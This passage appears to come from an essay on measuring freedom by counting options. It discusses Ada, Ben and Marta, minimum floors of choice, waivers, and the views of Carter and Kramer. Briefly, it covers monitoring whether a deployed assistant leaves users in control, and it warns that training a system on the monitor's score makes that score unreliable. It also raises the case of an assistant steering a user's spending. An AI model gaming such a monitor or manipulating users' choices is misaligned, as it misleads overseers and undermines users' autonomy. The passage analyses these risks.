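In the eight-town model, counting only towns, Ada's score falls from 9 bits to zero over her life whether she moves or stays, so a rule that her score must never fall would be broken at once. The rule would also stop Marta from eating a loaf unless new income made up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham's version applies to everyone's power together, so young people's options can offset those that old people lose as they age. But it could also allow some loss to Ben if other people gained enough.

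A fixed floor avoids these problems. If Marta must keep at least 5 bits of choice in shopping, four coins are enough, since they give her 35 bundles, or 5.13 bits. She can spend the other six as she likes, and the assistant gains nothing by talking her out of it. A floor also doesn't rank Ada above Ben. If everyone must have at least 1 bit of choice about where to live, Ben needs enough savings to live in one other town. The assistant would help him save that much and then have no preference about whether he used the money.

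Someone still has to set the floor and decide whether a person may go below it. The ascetic who gives away everything beyond subsistence would fall below most floors, and so might Marta if she spent all her savings on a farm. Letting people waive the floor would respect their plans, but someone pressured by a relative could waive it too. Asking people to confirm the waiver several times would be a more reliable way to catch mistakes than to detect pressure.

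Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest one way to monitor whether a deployed assistant leaves its users in control. Its operators could use interaction logs to compare how often users reach their goals with how often they would reach them by chance. This requires knowing which goal the user had each time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the result, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score a less reliable measurement.

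The most promising of these changes seems to be setting a modest minimum for a few broad goals and letting the user's own wishes decide everything above it. This gives people a way out of a bad situation without treating any additional money as an improvement. But the assistant then has to find out what its user wants, which option counting was meant to make unnecessary.

### The case for leaving the count alone

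Every repair depends on a judgement about which options, differences or goals matter. Some writers think a measure of freedom should do without such judgements. Puppe and Xu describe the view that any additional option increases freedom, whatever anyone thinks of that option. On that view, every option is essential, so their rule simply counts the options.

The philosopher Ian Carter defended value-free measurement in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has a value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people don't yet know what they will come to value. He concluded that how free someone is should be a question of fact. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), shared much of Carter's approach but thought that measuring a person's overall freedom also requires some evaluation.

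A strong argument for Carter's side is that the repairs can hide real losses. Suppose a government bans a small religion, and none of the preference orderings it lists as reasonable ranks that religion first. On the essential-options rule, nobody has lost any freedom. If the score weights goals by popularity, and one person in a thousand belongs to the religion, the ban barely lowers the score. A plain count records the loss of any religion in the same way, so a government can't hide the loss by declaring the believers unreasonable.

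In practice, the plain count requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether two candles of different colours are two options or one. Carter proposed measuring possible actions by their physical extent in space and time, which doesn't depend on anyone's categories. But this would probably favour mobility even more, because a journey across a continent covers far more space than a lifetime of conversations in one village.

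Carter could accept this result because he was measuring freedom, not welfare. He could say that Ada is freer than Ben without implying that her life is going better or that anyone should persuade Ben to become more like her. The bias towards liquidity is a fault only when someone treats the count as a measure of how well people live, or tells an assistant to maximise it.
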